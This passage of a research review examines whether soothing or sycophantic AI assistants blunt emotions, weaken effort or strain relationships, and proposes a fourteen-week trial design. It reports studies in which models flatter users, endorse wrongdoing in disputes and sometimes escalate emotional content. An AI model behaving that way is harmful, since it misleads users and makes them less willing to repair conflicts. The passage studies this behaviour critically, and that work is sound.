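The group that discussed non-personal topics also talked to ChatGPT every day, but their preferences barely changed, so the season or the habit of daily use probably doesn't explain the shift. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI at the end, though some may have prompted those replies by seeking validation.

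Preferring AI differs from being emotionally dependent on it. In Fang's analysis, people who discussed personal topics ended the month slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics, even though their preferences moved further toward AI. Someone may find a chatbot good for discussing a problem and not feel distressed when it is unavailable.

The results also come only from people who kept up with the study. Of the 2,539 who enrolled, the researchers excluded 644 for missing too many daily tasks and 101 for using the chatbot too little. Some of those excluded may have found the conversations dull or unhelpful, so results from the remaining 981 may overstate how much a month of use would increase the general public's desire for AI contact.

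### Mood and arousal after each conversation

Kirk and colleagues measured mood immediately before and after each conversation, but only among people who discussed emotional topics. These participants marked one point on an affect grid to show how pleasant they felt and how alert or activated they were. Relationship-seeking AI left them 2.5 percentage points more positive than relationship-avoiding AI did, after adjusting for how they felt beforehand.

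This benefit shrank over the month. Mood after talking to the friendlier versions fell by 0.12 points a session. The 0.04-point decline per session for the colder versions was not statistically significant. If both declines were steady, the friendlier versions' lead would have fallen from about 3.3 points to 1.8.

Arousal fell at every dose. This result looks more like blunting than any other in the trial, but people also become less alert when a task stops being new. A comparison group that filled in the same grid every weekday without talking to an AI would have shown how much arousal falls from repetition alone. Low arousal can also be pleasant, as when someone rests contentedly after dinner.

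*MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study comparing two stress-management chatbots, illustrates the difference between calm and numbness. Users of both chatbots began their sessions near the middle of the rating scales on average, and ended them feeling more pleasant, calmer and more in control. Their feelings moved away from neutral, whereas blunting would pull them toward it. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether a few quiet minutes alone would have worked as well.

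Assistants can also intensify feelings. While piloting their trial, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions to prevent this before the main trial began. Conversations in trials with such safeguards may therefore be calmer than conversations with assistants that lack them.

### Well-being after the conversations end

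The small lift in mood did not lead to better emotional or social health. Before and after the four weeks, Kirk and colleagues asked participants about depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness and contact with other people, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. The difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow, so a large average benefit or harm from relationship-seeking AI is unlikely.

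The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their emotional lives ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group did 0.09 standard deviations better than its single-session counterpart. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken time from something more beneficial rather than doing direct harm. This interpretation depends on comparing the two trials, and people willing to complete 20 sessions may differ from those who signed up for one.

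A fall in unpleasant feelings can offset a fall in pleasant ones, so neither the emotional score nor the average mood ratings could reliably reveal blunting. The trial's results are therefore compatible with some dampening of both kinds of feeling, but they provide no evidence that it happened.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. The researchers randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with health, work or relationships, or about their hobbies. Participants completed well-being questionnaires before the conversation, immediately afterwards, and two to three weeks later. One of the questionnaires measures positive and negative affect separately, but the researchers combined it with nine others into a single well-being score.

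Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02, and its interval included zero. About 76% of the people who had discussed a problem reported following the assistant's advice, compared with 60% of the hobby group. Those who followed advice improved more than those who did not, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies, so people who were ready to make changes may have been more likely both to follow advice and to improve.

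Averages could also hide harm to a few people. About 6% to 8% of people in each group became noticeably worse on short screening questionnaires for depression and anxiety, but the rates were similar whether they had discussed problems or hobbies.

The trial shows that an assistant can influence what people do without improving how they feel a few weeks later. It doesn't compare using an assistant with using none, because the hobby group also talked to GPT-4o. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies. A single conversation is too little exposure to test for gradual blunting, just as one tablet of sertraline would reveal little about the effects of taking it for a year.

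### Trials that found benefits

Trials of chatbots designed to improve well-being have been more encouraging. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* randomly assigned 486 American students to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to wait for access. By the sixth week, positive affect was 0.33 standard deviations higher in the app group than in the waiting group. Loneliness also fell faster in the app group, and sense of belonging improved. Depression and anxiety did not change significantly.

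This is one of the few trials lasting several weeks to report positive and negative affect separately. The app raised calm and left vigour and negative affect unchanged, whereas a general dampening of emotion would have lowered both positive and negative affect.

General-purpose assistants may not have the same benefits. Flourish suggested activities such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation, which could reduce loneliness even if talking to the chatbot did not. The waiting group received nothing comparable, so some of the improvement could have come from expecting to feel better. Two of the six authors worked for the company that makes the app, and a third held shares in it.

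*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared three five-minute conversations with a chatbot against writing about the same topics in a journal, and found that the chatbot improved people's happiness in the moment. Journaling is a better comparison than doing nothing because it also lets people express themselves. But the four-week trial shows that the mood boost from each conversation can shrink with repetition.

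*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. It also cites evidence that chatbots designed for clinical use reduce depression and distress, although the long-term effects remain uncertain. For a depressed person, lower distress may matter more than a small loss of excitement. The SSRI trials are a reason to measure pleasant feelings too, because antidepressants can relieve distress before they restore joy.

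### A year later

Four weeks may be too short for a serious problem to develop. Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 adults a year after a five-week experiment. During the experiment, the researchers had asked some of them to use an AI for at least ten minutes a day to talk through struggles, manage stress and build an emotional connection. These users became more attached to the AI but did not report becoming more dependent on it.

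People with stronger motives for using AI at the end of the experiment reported more problematic use a year later, even if they mainly wanted to find information or learn. The link depended more on whether they had come to use AI to manage their feelings than on how often they used it. A limit on daily minutes could therefore miss the people most at risk.

Some of this association may come from how the questionnaires are written. The original problematic-use scale counts turning to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as part of problematic use, so people who use AI to manage their feelings will tend to score higher. Suh and colleagues also measured problematic use only at the end, so some people may already have had difficulty controlling their use when they reported their motives.

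*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, for an average of 12 months. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 108 of those had stopped using the service. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and also came to use them more for companionship. The desire for contact with a chatbot can therefore last well beyond the first few weeks, at least among people who chose a companion service.

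Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. But the second survey measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Someone who was already losing touch with friends might have turned to Character.AI for company.

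## Does a soothing assistant change relationships and effort?

Unlike the Character.AI survey, experiments can show whether an assistant changes its users' friendships, because the researchers decide who gets which assistant. The most relevant experiments compare an assistant that agrees with its users to one that doesn't. Agreement helps make a conversation soothing, but an assistant can also comfort someone after a quarrel without telling them they were right.

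### Three weeks with an assistant that agrees

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 American adults and preregistered their plans before collecting data. Every assistant used GPT-4o and differed only in how it responded to users' views. The sycophantic version supported those views, while the neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because GPT-4o tends to flatter, the researchers added a second step to remove validating phrases from the neutral replies. Two of the studies also included a challenging version, which questioned users' reasoning.

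The shorter studies show why people might compare such an assistant with their friends. When 228 people rated the support they wanted on a personal problem, they valued understanding and validation much more from someone close to them than from an AI (by 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations). But another 391 people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and validation (by 0.73), though they found its practical advice no better.

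One conversation with a sycophantic assistant changed what people expected of a friend. In a third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed their problem with an assistant, and then predicted how a talk with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to be understood (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). These were only predictions, and the friend might have been easy to talk to.

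In the three-week main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no AI. Those with an assistant were asked to have 12 conversations about personal matters, and about 84% completed them all. The researchers chose situations in which the user might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm. Ordinary use, which includes many practical tasks such as recipes and spreadsheets, would probably have a weaker effect.

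People with the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for the neutral group (*d* = 0.20, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations). That gap is equivalent to about one person in five giving a rating one point lower. The groups spent about the same amount of time with other people (*d* = −0.03). Denton and colleagues warn that distorted expectations could eventually contribute to social withdrawal, but no sign of it appeared within three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, so this result needs replication more than their primary outcomes do.

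One of those primary outcomes was where people would turn for personal advice. Both groups leaned toward friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker in the sycophantic group (*d* = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted, which gives little reason to think it would keep growing over months. The outcome also reflects what people said they were inclined to do, which may differ from what they actually do.

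The experiment is evidence that a neutral assistant is better than a sycophantic one for social satisfaction, but it doesn't show that people would be better off with neither. Agreement may have made people less satisfied with their social lives, or the neutral assistant may have made people more satisfied, for instance by helping them see the other side of a quarrel. The main article reports no comparison between the sycophantic group and the people who used no AI. Those people completed only the surveys at the beginning and end, while the others also answered questions during the three weeks.

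### Disappointment or numbness?

Ibrahim and colleagues' results fit a contrast effect, in which friends merely seem dull beside the assistant, better than a general loss of feeling. Someone going numb should have got less out of the assistant as well as their friends, but people with the sycophantic assistant consistently felt better after their conversations than people with the other versions did, and they felt increasingly understood by it. Their emotional well-being also did not differ from that of the other groups with an assistant. The researchers did not ask about food or music, so they could not fully test this explanation.

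The researchers also used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate change. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by their assistant. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, so agreement had narrowed it by 0.43. Each point of narrowing went with a drop in satisfaction of about 0.18 points, which gives

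0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08 points

or 41% of the total difference in satisfaction (95% interval for the indirect effect 0.03 to 0.14 points). Feeling understood by the assistant did not explain the difference by itself. Nor did people in the sycophantic group feel significantly less understood by other people. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore argue that friends and family seemed less satisfying because the assistant had come so close to matching them.

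This is a reasonable interpretation, but the mediation result is weaker evidence than the experiment it comes from. Random assignment makes the 0.43 a causal effect of the assistant, but not the 0.18, because nobody randomly assigned the gap. A woman whose husband ignored her all week would feel less understood by people, which would narrow her gap, and she would also be less satisfied with her social life, even if she never compared him with a chatbot. Enough people like her could produce much of the link between the gap and satisfaction. More than half of the original difference also remained after the researchers accounted for the gap, though it was no longer statistically significant.

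Another possibility is that people's social lives really did get slightly worse. The sycophantic assistant gave more self-centred advice than the other versions, and its users reported stronger intentions to follow it. Doing so for three weeks could have made some of their time with other people unpleasant. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens when people repeatedly act on the advice.

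People may also want to return to an assistant without finding it better than a person. In two experiments by Shi and colleagues, people said whether they would prefer to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had preferred the AI rated its support above the human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, even if they had originally preferred a human. The human listeners were other participants, so these results are weak evidence of how an assistant compares with an old friend.

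In their last study, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels and asked which they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic version, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to mention useful advice. Each trial lasted only three turns, so these preferences reflect first impressions.

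### Less willing to apologize

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether people would try to repair a conflict. This is closer to behavior than dissatisfaction with friends, which is a perception.

The researchers first measured how sycophantic ordinary assistants are. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the posters' actions in 51% of cases on average.

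Three experiments with 2,405 people then compared sycophantic replies with replies that disapproved of the user's actions. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns of live chat. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed participants' ratings on 7-point scales. Willingness to repair included apologizing, trying to improve the situation and changing one's own behavior.

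| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The live chat was the most realistic test and had the smallest effects. Willingness to repair the relationship fell by about 10%, or roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which is still noticeable for one short conversation. In an exploratory analysis of participants' letters to the other person, 50% of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Writing a letter for researchers is closer to apologizing than ticking a box is, but nobody followed up to see whether the participants reconciled.

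The comparison probably overstates the effect of agreement. The other replies told people they had behaved badly, and some of the difference may come from that criticism making people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral baseline, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

These people had become more convinced that they were right, which could explain their unwillingness to apologize without any blunting of guilt. Someone who believes he did nothing wrong may feel no guilt about a quarrel and still be capable of feeling terrible about something else. In the equation for felt response, the assistant would have changed the value of the event but not the gain. The experiments measured judgments and intentions, so they can't settle how strongly anyone felt.

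Making a reply friendlier and more human did not significantly affect either outcome, but endorsing the user's actions affected both. An assistant may therefore be able to soothe someone with kind words after a quarrel without making them less likely to apologize, as long as it doesn't also tell them they were right.

Knowing about sycophancy does not seem to protect people from it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered their trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but it did not reliably change their belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the relationship. They also felt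 just as understood and cared for. Every group used the same sycophantic chatbot, so the experiment can't confirm that sycophancy reduces willingness to apologize.

### Giving up without the assistant

Researchers studying effort have mostly looked at assistants that do people's work for them. Solving fractions for someone is very different from soothing their distress, so these studies offer only indirect evidence on whether a mood-optimizing assistant could cause apathy. Their clear advantage is that the researchers recorded what people did.

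*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomized experiments with a total of 1,222 people. One group worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a person could type "answer?" and get one immediately. The other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do without help. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right.

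| Last three problems | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with an assistant could pass that test without knowing any fractions, so the AI group may have kept more weak students. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The reading experiment found a clearer difference in skipping but was the smallest of the three. Together,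 the experiments are fairly good evidence that people did worse once the assistant was gone, and weaker evidence that they gave up more.

How often people skipped problems varied with how they had used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later skipped 13% of the problems, compared with 5% for those who had asked for hints or explanations. The two groups had done about equally well on the pretest, but people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for answers may already have cared less about fractions.

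Liu and colleagues suggest that an assistant changes people's idea of how long a task should take, so working alone seems harder after they have gotten answers in seconds. This resembles the contrast effect in friendships, where people expected to need more effort to be understood after talking to an assistant that agreed with them. Haloperidol acted differently in the handgrip experiment, making people less willing to work without giving them an easier alternative for comparison. Liu and colleagues' explanation is still a hypothesis. Their experiments also can't show whether people had become less responsive to reward, as lower reinforcement sensitivity would imply, because a correct answer earned them nothing extra.

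All of this happened within about 15 minutes, and nobody knows whether the effect would last until the next day. Other experiments have found no such harm. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on a test they took alone immediately afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. They also found learning more enjoyable. The advantage lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

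*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no evidence that using AI harmed people's performance once they lost access to it, and less educated participants did modestly better. However, the follow-up questions came straight after the main task and concerned the same problem, so people could use what the assistant had just told them. Liu's participants had to solve new problems, which is a harder test of whether they could manage alone.

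### Less pleasure in creative work

Motivation also depends on whether people enjoy what they are doing. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 201 Americans and 250 Britons to recall one creative work they had made alone and one made with AI, and to rate how they had felt while making each. On a 7-point scale, intrinsic motivation (wanting to do something for its own sake) averaged 4.93 for the Americans' solo work and 4.08 for their work with AI. For the Britons, the averages were 4.81 and 4.21. Positive affect was about 0.9 points lower with AI in both groups.

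Negative affect hardly changed among the Americans (1.76 working alone and 1.85 with AI), although they felt somewhat more guilt and shame about the work they made with AI. Carson and colleagues call this pattern "creative anhedonia", which fits because only pleasure fell, though negative affect was already low and had little room to fall.

These differences, of 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations, are larger than those in the three-week experiment on sycophancy, but the evidence for them is weaker. People chose which works to make with AI, and they may have made the ones they cared about most without it. They also relied on memory. Even if AI took some of the pleasure out of making a poem, the poet might enjoy writing the next one alone as much as before.

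Carson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and others, which found that after using AI, people lost more intrinsic motivation than those who had relied on their own effort, and they became more bored. That could make someone less inclined to start the next poem. But boredom is itself unpleasant, and a person whose feelings had all faded should be less troubled by it.

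## How could an assistant be tested for blunting?

Carson and colleagues asked people about pleasant feelings as well as unpleasant ones. Otherwise, they would have missed that people enjoyed creative work less with AI. Researchers testing antidepressants often asked only about distress, and they recorded side effects in ways that made blunting easy to miss. Anyone testing an assistant could repeat these mistakes.

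### How medicine missed it

Antidepressant trials usually count patients as in remission once they have few symptoms left. On the 17-item Hamilton scale, which a clinician fills in, the usual cut-off is a score of 7 or less. *Broader conceptualization of remission assessed by the remission from depression questionnaire* (Montoya, Lebrec and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which about half of the patients who met this standard did not consider themselves to be in remission. Patients cared more about positive mental health, feeling like their normal selves and getting back to their usual activities. All 613 Spanish patients in the paper's own study met the Hamilton standard, but about a quarter fell short on a questionnaire that also covered these things.

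A trial of an assistant should therefore measure pleasant feelings separately, but a general well-being score may miss other aspects of blunting. In *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part II*, Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022) gave 752 blunted patients a five-item well-being scale, with items such as feeling active and vigorous. Patients who had lost more positive emotion scored lower (a correlation of −0.47), but scores had almost no link with general reduction in emotions (−0.07) or detachment from others (−0.05), the two ODQ domains that the ODQ's developers tentatively linked to the drug. Everyone in the survey was blunted, which probably weakened all the correlations, but the link with positive emotions was still clear. A trial should therefore also include the 20 ODQ items that don't mention a drug.

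Patients on antidepressants rarely volunteer that they have sexual problems. Landén, Högberg and Thase (2005), in *Incidence of Sexual Side Effects in Refractory Depression*, studied 119 patients who were still depressed after at least four weeks on citalopram or paroxetine. Clinicians first asked an open question, such as whether the patient had felt different since starting treatment. Seven patients (6%) mentioned a sexual problem. When the clinicians then asked directly about desire and orgasm, 49 of the same patients (41%) reported one. In the manufacturer's trials before citalopram went on sale, which relied on open questions, only 1.3% of women reported reduced desire. In Landén's study, 35% of the women on citalopram did, although their depression may have caused some of this.

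*SSRI-induced sexual dysfunction* (1997) reports a similar gap. Among 344 people who had no sexual problems before taking an SSRI, 14% volunteered a problem and 58% reported one when asked. According to *Frequency of Sexual Dysfunction in Patients Treated with Desvenlafaxine*, the share who volunteered a problem had risen to 44% in a 2019 study, possibly because patients and doctors had become more aware of the problem. Few people have heard that an assistant might dull their feelings, so a company that waited for complaints would probably receive very few.

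Doctors also miss side effects that patients find very troubling. Zimmerman, Galione and colleagues (2010), in *Underrecognition of Clinically Significant Side Effects in Depressed Outpatients*, gave 300 patients a checklist of 31 side effects straight after an appointment. Of these patients, 90% reported at least one, but the psychiatrists had noted any side effect for only 26%. Among patients who rated how much trouble the effects caused, 52% had one that was very or extremely troubling, and the psychiatrists had noted a side effect for 29%. The checklist had no item for emotional blunting, so the study couldn't have detected it.

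Direct questions can also produce false alarms. *Rapid overview of systematic reviews of nocebo effects* summarizes reviews of side effects that patients report while taking a placebo. One review found that the odds of reporting an effect were 2.6 times higher with structured questions, while another found no difference for 21 of 24 kinds of effect. Researchers testing an assistant should therefore ask every group, including people without an assistant, the same questions. They should begin with an open question, because a list of symptoms could influence the answer.

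### When patients and doctors disagree

In the survey of 752 patients, 383 psychiatrists and primary care doctors also answered questions about 766 patients of their own. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* compares how often each group agreed with statements about the antidepressant.

| Statement about the antidepressant | Patients | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents the patient from feeling emotions in some way | 45% | 30% |
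| It makes the patient not care about things that should matter | 40% | 17% |
| It makes the patient feel disconnected from other people | 42% | 16% |
| It prevents pleasant emotions | 33% | 13% |
| The patient has stopped it or considered stopping because of emotional effects | 39% | 18% |

The gap was widest for disconnection from other people, which a doctor has little chance to see in a short appointment. But the comparison exaggerates how much doctors miss, because the two groups described different patients. All the patients who answered had said they were blunted, while the doctors described the last two eligible patients they had seen, who did not have to be blunted. The doctors' estimate that 23% of their patients were blunted is better evidence that they miss cases, since surveys that ask patients directly put the figure at about half. Those surveys used different samples too, so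 the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

The survey paper suggests that some patients become indifferent to their own blunting and so don't report it. If that is right, even a direct question could miss the blunting. A trial of an assistant should therefore also ask someone who knows the participant well and may notice a change, like the husband who heard "no excitement" in his wife's voice.

Reports that do reach a safety database may still be hard to find. De las Cuevas notes that the standard dictionary for coding side effects has several terms for overlapping experiences, including numbness, apathy and anhedonia. The choice of term can depend on the reporter's language and local coding habits. If 90 similar reports are split equally among three terms, a search for one term finds only 30. AI companies could have the same problem if one employee files a complaint under "boredom" and another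 files a similar one under "loneliness". They would need to agree on definitions before collecting reports, and keep users' original words so that others can recode the reports.

### A fourteen-week trial

A first trial should recruit adults who are not depressed, because depression already weakens pleasure. Researchers would randomly assign them to three groups. One would get an assistant whose training rewards signs of a better mood, another the same model trained without that reward, and the third no assistant.

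A test needs a group without an assistant to find out whether people would be better off with none. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, note that the month-long ChatGPT trial had no such group. The group without an assistant would need something else to do for the same number of minutes a day. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial, the comparison group played word games on a site with an interface, advertisements and rewards similar to the chatbot's. The researchers waited until the end to ask permission to read people's conversations, because participants might have written differently if they had expected readers.

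| Weeks | Assistant or word games | Participants' reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Neither | Every evening |
| 3–6 | Daily | Once a week |
| 7–10 | Daily | Every evening |
| 11–12 | Neither | Once a week |
| 13–14 | Neither | Every evening |

Eight weeks of use is longer than most existing trials, but a slow effect needs time to appear. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, the gain in positive affect was 0.23 standard deviations at week 4 and 0.33 at week 6, so a trial that stopped after a month would have underestimated it. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, however little they used the assistant, as the analysis in that trial did. Otherwise, people who found the assistant numbing and stopped using it would drop out of the results.

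Each evening, participants would describe the best and worst things that happened that day outside the chat. They would rate how good or bad each event was and how strong their pleasant and unpleasant feelings had been. As a simple measure of drive, they would name something optional they planned to do the next day and later report whether they had done it. They would also rate how close they felt to a particular friend or partner.

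That friend or partner would rate the participant's enthusiasm, affection and initiative in weeks 2, 10 and 14, preferably without knowing which assistant the participant had. If the friend noticed less enthusiasm but the participant reported feeling as much as ever, the participant might not have noticed a change, or might only be showing less emotion. The friend's ratings couldn't show which was true, but they would reveal a change that self-report alone would miss.

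The final four weeks, when people stop using the assistant, are like lowering a patient's dose. If the assistant had blunted their emotions, their reactions should start to recover. Sadness at losing the assistant would instead suggest dependence.

### The slope test

The equation for felt response can now become a regression, which estimates how strongly feelings follow events in each group. Let *G* be the value of the day's best event, *B* the severity of its worst event, and *M* equal 1 for people with the mood-tuned assistant and 0 for people with the neutral one. Then

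*F* = *b* + *g* × *G* − *h* × *B* + *M* × (Δ*b* + Δ*g* × *G* − Δ*h* × *B*) + person + error

As before, *F* is the felt response, *b* is the baseline, and *g* and *h* are the gains for good and bad events, which are slopes in a regression. The terms marked Δ measure how the mood-tuned group differs from the neutral group. The "person" term accounts for some people usually being happier than others. A second set of Δ terms would cover the group with no assistant.

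If Δ*g* and Δ*h* are both negative, both slopes have shrunk, which is common dampening. If only Δ*h* is negative, the assistant has brought selective relief. A negative Δ*g* alone is closer to anhedonia, and a positive Δ*b* with unchanged slopes is baseline lift.

Suppose feelings run from 0 to 100, with a baseline of 50, and each point of a good event adds 4 while each point of a bad event subtracts 5. On a day with a good event worth 5 and a bad event worth 4, a person with the neutral assistant ends up at 50. If the mood-tuned assistant has cut both effects by a quarter, its user also ends up at 50, so their average moods are the same. But on a day with a good event worth 6 and a bad event worth 1, the neutral assistant's user reaches 69 and the mood-tuned assistant's user reaches only about 64. With a good event worth 1 and a bad event worth 6, they fall to 24 and about 31.

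The imipramine trial that Wichers and colleagues analyzed is a useful precedent. *Reduced stress-sensitivity or increased reward experience* (2009) reports that six weeks of the drug weakened patients' negative reactions to unpleasant activities and strengthened their positive reactions to pleasant ones. But part of the change came from how patients judged the activities. Researchers testing an assistant could account for this by having strangers who don't know the participant's group rate written descriptions of the events. If an assistant helps someone see a lost contract as less of a disaster, the slope of mood against the strangers' ratings will shrink, but the slope against the person's own ratings may not.

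Researchers could also create some of the events themselves, for example by sending each participant an unexpected £5 on a few randomly chosen days. They would know the amount and date of each payment, so a weaker reaction to the money couldn't come from a difference in the events people happened to have.

A statistically nonsignificant Δ*g* would not establish selective relief, because a small trial could easily miss a real loss of joy. The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter, such as 10% of the slope for good events. They should claim selective relief only if the slope for bad events has fallen and the 95% interval for Δ*g* rules out a loss that large.

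### Habituation and survey fatigue

Users will probably find any assistant less exciting after a few weeks, so the daily reports leave out conversations with it, and participants rate the assistant separately. If only their ratings of the assistant fall, habituation is a more likely explanation than blunting.

Survey fatigue is harder to rule out because it can look exactly like common dampening. Careless event ratings contain more random error, which pulls the estimated slopes toward zero. If real differences between events account for 60% of the variation in event ratings instead of 80%, the estimated slope shrinks by a quarter even if nobody feels any less. A tired participant may also choose the middle of every scale, which would hide both joy and distress.

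All three groups would fill in the same reports, so the effects of fatigue would largely cancel out unless one group tired more than the others. People bored by one of the assistants, for example, might rush their answers more than people playing word games. The researchers should compare how often each group skips reports, how quickly they answer and how often they give the same rating to everything. They could also ask how much blue a picture contains, as Durso and colleagues did with acetaminophen. If one group's answers to that question also drifted toward the middle, people had probably changed how they used rating scales rather than how they felt.

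### How many people?

For a simple comparison of two groups, such as their ODQ scores at week 10, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a difference of *d* = 0.2 standard deviations, about the size of the effects in the three-week sycophancy trial, the formula gives 392 people per group, or 393 with less rounding. Three groups would need 1,179 people in total. If a fifth of participants were expected to drop out, the researchers should start with 492 per group.

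Differences in slope need more people because a few weeks of reports give only a rough estimate of each person's slope. If *s* is the variance of the true slopes between people and *e* is the error variance of each person's estimated slope, then detecting *d* = 0.2 in the true slopes takes about

*n* = 393 × (1 + *e*/*s*)

Suppose the average slope for good events is 0.4 and the standard deviation between people is 0.2. Then *s* is 0.04, and a difference of 0.2 standard deviations means the average slope falls by 0.04, or 10%. If the unexplained variation in daily feelings is about as large as the variation in events, *e* is roughly 1 divided by the number of daily reports.

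| Daily reports per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 7 | About 1,800 |
| 28 | About 740 |
| 56 | About 570 |

These inputs are only illustrative, and a pilot study would have to supply real ones. But they show why the trial collects four weeks of daily reports near the end of the eight weeks of use. Collecting only one week of reports would more than double the number of participants needed, while adding another four weeks would reduce each group by fewer than 200 people and worsen survey fatigue.

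Common dampening requires a fall in both slopes. If the trial has an independent 80% chance of detecting each fall, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. Raising that to 80% takes about 980 people per group, or roughly 2,900 in all before allowing for dropout. That would be a large study but not an unrealistic one, since Kirk and colleagues enrolled 2,028 people in their month-long trial.

### What existing benchmarks measure

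Running such a trial for every new model would be slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on benchmarks, standard sets of tests that they can run automatically. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) is the broadest one on AI's effects. It combines 26 benchmarks and 809 metrics, and has scored ten models over 48,540 conversations. Its subjects include autonomy, emotional dependence and creativity. But the conversations are simulated, so the scores measure how the models behave, not what happens to people, such as whether they enjoy things less after two months of use.

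*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) looks for warning signs in real conversations. It separates emotional reliance, which can be harmless, from overreliance, which is increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. These signs are useful for detecting dependence, but someone whose feelings had faded might write short, calm messages and show none of them. Chat logs also don't show how the person behaves with friends.

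Other tests are even narrower. *Positive Alignment* (2026) notes that current evaluations of human flourishing, such as the Flourishing AI Benchmark, mostly score answers to single questions. It suggests using immediate changes in people's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to predict their later well-being. These changes would be quick to measure, but a soothing conversation could raise all three in the short term, so researchers would first have to show that they predict well-being months later.

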